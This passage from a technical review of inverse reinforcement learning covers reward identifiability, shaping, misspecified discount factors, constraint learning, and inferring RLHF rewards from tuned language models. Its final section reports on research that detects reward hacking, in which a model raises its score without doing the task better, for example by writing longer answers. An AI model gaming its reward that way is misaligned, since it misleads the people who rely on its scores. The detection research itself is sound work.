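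The 2011 highway test led to similar conclusions. The expert drove as fast as possible, but at no more than twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle. GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods on the training roads when the features were discrete, but far better on new roads. The older methods had learned rewards that worked on the training roads but relied on the wrong features. GPIRL did about equally well with human and simulated demonstrations, which suggests that the maximum entropy model describes human error in this task reasonably well.

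These tests disadvantaged margin methods in two ways. The simulated experts followed the maximum entropy model exactly, so GPIRL and maximum entropy IRL had the right model of the noise. Levine and colleagues also chose tasks that are difficult for linear rewards, and they expected a linear method such as maximum entropy IRL to match GPIRL when good features are available. They scored every method by its optimal policy, because scoring random policies would have penalised margin methods unfairly. But linear rewards cannot explain why maximum entropy IRL beat LEARCH, which can learn non-linear costs. The difference in how the two methods treat noise is a more likely reason.

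Objectworld and the highway task both became common tests for later methods. Jin (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, used them as standard benchmarks for a method that learns the features along with the reward. Newer comparisons do not always include margin methods. For example, *Gridworld navigation*, in the econirl software documentation, leaves maximum margin planning out of its results. The 2023 Google Maps study tested it on real trips, where the true reward is unknown, and it again scored below the probabilistic methods.

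## How far the recovered reward can be trusted

In the highway tests of 2011, several learned rewards worked on the training roads and failed on new ones. Reproducing behaviour where the learner observed it is much easier than planning in a new environment. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the task never changes, a learner can copy the first demonstration forever without knowing the reward. To plan in a new environment, the learner needs a reward that correctly ranks behaviour the expert never had a reason to show.

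*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the early methods as aiming only at the first goal. It counts maximum margin planning among them, which is a little harsh because that method was built to plan on unseen maps. But the method's guarantee for a new map holds only if the map comes from the same source as the training maps.

### Shaping and a change of environment

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, and these terms cancel along any path. But many learners fit a reward that depends only on the state and action, so the shaping term contains the expected value of Φ(s′) under the original transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, the terms no longer cancel.

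Suppose the agent in the two-state example has two buttons, A and B. From either state, A leads to s2 and B leads to s1, so the steady expert always presses A. Suppose also that SCIRL has one feature per state-action pair instead of one per state, and that the expert's action must again lead by 1 in both states. A reward of −1 in s1 and 1 in s2 meets this requirement, but SCIRL returns the shortest vector that meets it.

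| State and button | Reward by state | SCIRL's answer |
|---|---|---|
| s1, A (expert) | −1 | 0.2 |
| s1, B | −1 | −0.6 |
| s2, A (expert) | 1 | 0.6 |
| s2, B | 1 | −0.2 |

The last column is the middle one plus a shaping term with Φ(s1) = −0.8 and Φ(s2) = 0.8. For A in s1, the term is 0.5·0.8 + 0.8 = 1.2, which turns −1 into 0.2. Both rewards give the expert the same leads, so no recording from this environment is enough to distinguish them. SCIRL returns the last column only because its squared length is 0.8, while the middle column's is 4.

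If the buttons are swapped, so that A leads to s1 and B to s2, an agent with the state rewards presses B and stays in s2. With SCIRL's rewards, it stays in s1 and presses A forever, for a total of 0.4. Pressing B would give a reward of −0.6 immediately and lead to a state worth 0.8, or 0.4 after discounting, for a total of −0.2. Always pressing A is the right behaviour if the expert just liked pressing A, but the worst possible if the expert liked being in s2.

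Attaching the reward to transitions, R(s,s′), protects it against the swap but not against a new discount factor. For example, shaping the state rewards (0, 1) at γ = 0.5 with Φ(s1) = 0 and Φ(s2) = 4 gives a reward of 2 for moving from s1 to s2, −1 for each step of staying in s2, and 0 for staying in s1. Going to s2 and staying there is then worth 2 − 1 = 1 with γ = 0.5 but 2 − 9 = −7 with γ = 0.9, so under the new discount factor the agent never leaves s1.

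In this example, features that describe only states rule out shaping, but they do not determine the rewards of unvisited states. In the three-state version, Ng and Russell's program gives s1 and s3 equal rewards at every λ below the threshold. If something blocks the way to s2, an agent with that reward has no reason to prefer one over the other, even though their true rewards may differ greatly.

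### What demonstrations identify

The feasible reward set contains every reward that explains the demonstrations. Ng and Russell's inequalities define this set for an optimal expert. A more precise description exists for experts who follow the maximum entropy model, which uses soft values and known randomness. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that such an expert's choices depend only on the differences between action values in the same state. A change in the reward that raises all of a state's action values equally therefore does not change the behaviour.

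*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the resulting theorem that, for fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor, behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries. The expert's policy fixes n(k − 1) of them, and the other n are the values of Φ. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward is also undetermined in states the expert's behaviour never reaches.

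A learner can make the recovered reward unique by adding a normalisation, such as a fixed average reward in each state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule, which gives the learner a well-defined reward to estimate. Like a margin, these rules select one of the possible rewards without adding evidence that it is the true one.

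*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that observing the same maximum entropy expert in two sufficiently different environments, or with two discount factors, typically determines the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. A false reward can fit both sets of observations only if it differs from the true one by a shaping term in each environment.

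The two buttons make a simple test. Let Φ be the potential in the original environment and Ψ the potential after the swap, and require the two shaping terms to agree for all four state-action pairs. Comparing A with B in the same state gives

Φ(s2) − Φ(s1) = −(Ψ(s2) − Ψ(s1)),

and comparing the same button in the two states gives

Φ(s2) − Φ(s1) = Ψ(s2) − Ψ(s1).

Both equations hold only if the differences are zero, which leaves just a constant. Keeping the same buttons and changing γ from 0.5 to 0.9 also works, because the first equation then becomes 0.5(Φ(s2) − Φ(s1)) = 0.9(Ψ(s2) − Ψ(s1)).

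*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a general matrix-rank test for whether observing several experts identifies the reward they share. A user may not need full identification, since *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that linearly independent transition matrices across environments guarantee transfer even when the reward remains partly unknown. In games, however, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that observing one fixed pair of policies can be too little even when the goal is only to predict a player's best responses.

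These theorems use the expert's exact action probabilities. A margin method uses only which action should score highest, so a second environment adds inequalities and shrinks the set of feasible rewards, but usually not to a single reward. In the button example, an expert who presses B after the swap rules out the reward SCIRL first recovered but leaves many others feasible.

### Choosing the tasks

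An optimal expert can still reveal the whole reward if the learner controls the tasks. Amin and colleagues assume that the expert acts on an unknown reward θ(s), which is the same in every task, plus a task reward R(s) that the learner knows. In one reference state, θ and R are both 0 and the expert cannot leave. In every other state, the expert can either stay or move to the reference state.

If the human stays in s, then θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero, and if the human leaves, it is at most zero. The learner can therefore change R(s) to run a binary search for θ(s) in all states at once. With rewards between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations locate every θ(s) to within 0.01, however many states there are. The search also recovers the scale of θ, which an ordinary demonstration leaves open, because it measures θ against the known task reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement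 Learning* gives a version that changes only the environment.

Real tasks rarely have this form. When the learner cannot choose them, Amin and colleagues have it keep an ellipsoid of possible rewards and plan for the reward c at its centre. If its policy falls short of the human's by more than ε, the human demonstrates. The learner then keeps only the rewards θ for which

(θ − c)·(μₑ − μ) ≥ 0,

where μₑ and μ are the expert's and the learner's feature expectations, and fits a new ellipsoid around them.

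Each mistake shrinks the ellipsoid, so the learner makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes for d features. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 1,065. In the worst case, any algorithm's expected number of mistakes is at least on the order of d log(1/ε). The learner may never identify the reward, even though its mistakes are limited. The guarantee depends on a human who notices every serious mistake and demonstrates optimally.

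### When the model of the expert is wrong

Identification results assume that the learner knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate give necessary and sufficient conditions for how far an expert's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models of this process before the learner draws false conclusions about the reward.

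Assuming the wrong discount factor can make the learned reward reverse the expert's preference. Suppose an expert can reach a snack with reward 4 in one step or a meal with reward 10 in two, and either choice ends the episode. With γ = 0.3, the discounted rewards are 0.3·4 = 1.2 for the snack and 0.09·10 = 0.9 for the meal, so the expert takes the snack. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 and limits both rewards to between −1 and 1 maximises 0.9x − 0.81y, where x is the snack's reward and y is the meal's, and gets x = 1 and y = −1. If both are later one step away, the expert takes the meal, but an agent with the learned reward takes the snack.

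The expert looks perfectly optimal under the wrong model, so the fit does not reveal the error. Slack and balanced weights don't help here, because they are designed for demonstrations that no reward explains. When the expert is only noisy, as in the earlier routing problem, the misfit is at least visible.

The learner's model of the world can also be incomplete. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model omits relevant states, the learned reward can mix the traveller's preferences with their beliefs and constraints. For example, if the model leaves out speed limits, a driver who keeps to 50 km/h because of the limit may appear to enjoy driving slowly.

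### A test with hidden safety constraints

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether rewards can carry such constraints to a new task. The experts have different goals but obey the same limits on how often certain events may happen. The learner sees their demonstrations and must then pursue a new goal within those limits.

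They first prove that a reward cannot always represent a limit. Suppose an agent has two actions and may take each at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin. A reward that makes this policy optimal must value both actions equally, but then always taking the first action is also optimal, even though it breaks the limit. Adding a penalty shared by all experts doesn't solve this. If one expert has no preference and another values the second action more, both must toss the coin, and no single penalty can make both of them indifferent.

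Lindner and colleagues adapted IRL in three ways. The first version averages the rewards inferred from all the experts and adds the average to the new goal's reward. The second splits each inferred reward into an individual part and a shared penalty. The third is given the experts' true goals and infers only the penalty. Their maximum-margin baselines used a linear program like Ng and Russell's, with rewards between −1 and 1.

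The maximum-margin test used 3×3 grids with two goal cells, three cells with limited visits and two constraints, over 100 random seeds. The learned policies broke the limits, with slightly higher returns and worse violations than maximum entropy baselines on the same grids. Lindner and colleagues show the violations only as curves and don't report rates.

The larger transfer tests used only maximum entropy IRL, on 10×10 grids. The test conditions either matched training, moved the goals, or removed the random moves present during training. None of the IRL methods learned safe policies in any setting, though they came closest when nothing changed.

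In a driving simulator, the learner saw cars turn left and right at an intersection and then had to go straight. The rules allowed collisions in at most 5% of steps and speeding in at most 20%. The IRL policies usually avoided crashes but broke the speed limit and drove too close to other cars. Violations became much more frequent with the new goal. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the penalty for breaking the rules was no longer the right size. In a margin program, the size of a penalty depends partly on the bound on the rewards, so it isn't guaranteed to outweigh a new goal.

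Their own method, CoCoRL, learns constraints without learning a reward. It takes the convex hull of the demonstrations' feature expectations, the same construction that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses for its list of policies, and allows only policies whose feature expectations lie inside it. Each constraint limits a weighted sum of features, so a policy whose feature expectations are an average of those of safe demonstrations is also safe, even after the dynamics change. Because the method is this cautious, it needed about 200 driving demonstrations to reach high returns, and when it found no permitted policy, the car stood still before the intersection.

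The comparison puts IRL at a disadvantage by design, because the experts obeyed limits that a reward may not be able to express. The evidence about margin methods comes from very small grids. Still, the proofs apply to any method that replaces limits with a reward, so a better margin rule would not remove the problem.

### Inferring the reward behind a language model

Developers often tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on human judgements scores the outputs. Outsiders rarely see that reward, so researchers have tried to infer it from the tuned model's behaviour. In *Learning from Failures* (October 2025), Patel, Bou and colleagues did this for models whose training reward they knew.

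They tuned four small models (135 million to 410 million parameters) to avoid toxic text, using a public toxicity classifier as the reward. For each model, they then collected 20,000 pairs of responses to the same prompts, one from the original model and one from the tuned model. The learner treats the tuned model's response as preferred.

Each output counts as a single action, so the learner needs no planning. If Δ is the preferred output's lead in reward, the margin version minimises the average of

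max(0, M − Δ), with M = 0.8.

The maximum entropy version uses log(1 + exp(−Δ)) instead. The failure-aware versions add a correction trained on pairs that the current reward gets wrong or scores almost equally, and the margin version requires a larger lead on these pairs. Patel and colleagues select the pairs either by their small leads or by using true toxicity labels.

The table gives the results for the 410-million-parameter model. AUC is the chance that the reward ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one. STARC measures the distance between the learned and true rewards after removing differences of scale and shift, so lower is better.

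| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Margin, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Margin, failures from small leads | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from small leads | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

In Patel and colleagues' table, both versions without labels classify best but are further from the true reward than the ordinary methods. This contradicts their statement that the version without labels has the lowest STARC distance. Only the versions that use true labels come closer than the ordinary methods, by at most 11%, and someone auditing a model with an unknown objective would not have those labels. Good classification is therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the training reward.

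The learned rewards were useful for training. When Patel and colleagues used them to tune an original model again, toxicity fell to about 6% with the failure-aware reward and 9% with the standard one, compared with 4% for the true reward. This tests for similar behaviour on a similar task, which is the easier of the two goals.

Requiring larger margins on failures provably shrinks the feasible set of rewards, but the smaller set may not contain the true reward. The tuned model will sometimes produce the more toxic output of a pair, and requiring that output to score higher by any positive margin excludes the true reward, however it is scaled.

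The margin loss also discards information about how strong a preference is. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the original model gives equally often, and the tuned model gives the first one 90% of the time. When the two models' answers differ, the tuned model's answer is then the first one 90% of the time. The margin loss is smallest when the first answer's reward is 0.8 higher than the second's, while the maximum entropy loss gives a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. If the tuned model gives the first answer only 60% of the time, the margin loss still gives a difference of 0.8, while the maximum entropy loss gives ln 1.5, or about 0.4.

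Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, build on the maximum entropy loss. They use a standard model of RLHF in which the tuned model's probability for an output is proportional to the original model's probability times exp(R/β). The reward is then β times the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned probability to the original, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term acts as shaping because it changes the reward of every output for a given prompt by the same amount. They train the learner to pick out one output from the tuned model among several from the original.

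Beigi and colleagues wanted to detect reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better, for example by writing longer answers. Their method splits the learned reward into interpretable features and looks for those with unusually high contributions on known examples of hacking. They report that the learned reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward, and that the method identified hacking features with more than 90% precision. Models trained on the learned reward won between 48% and 52% of their comparisons with the original tuned models.

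Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same model and do not claim to recover the exact training reward. They want a reward that explains how tuning changed the model's behaviour. If the original model already had a habit and tuning didn't change it, the two sets of outputs don't differ in that respect, so the method can't reveal whether the training reward favoured the habit. Patel and colleagues also caution that their reward is specific to toxicity and may miss the model's broader preferences.
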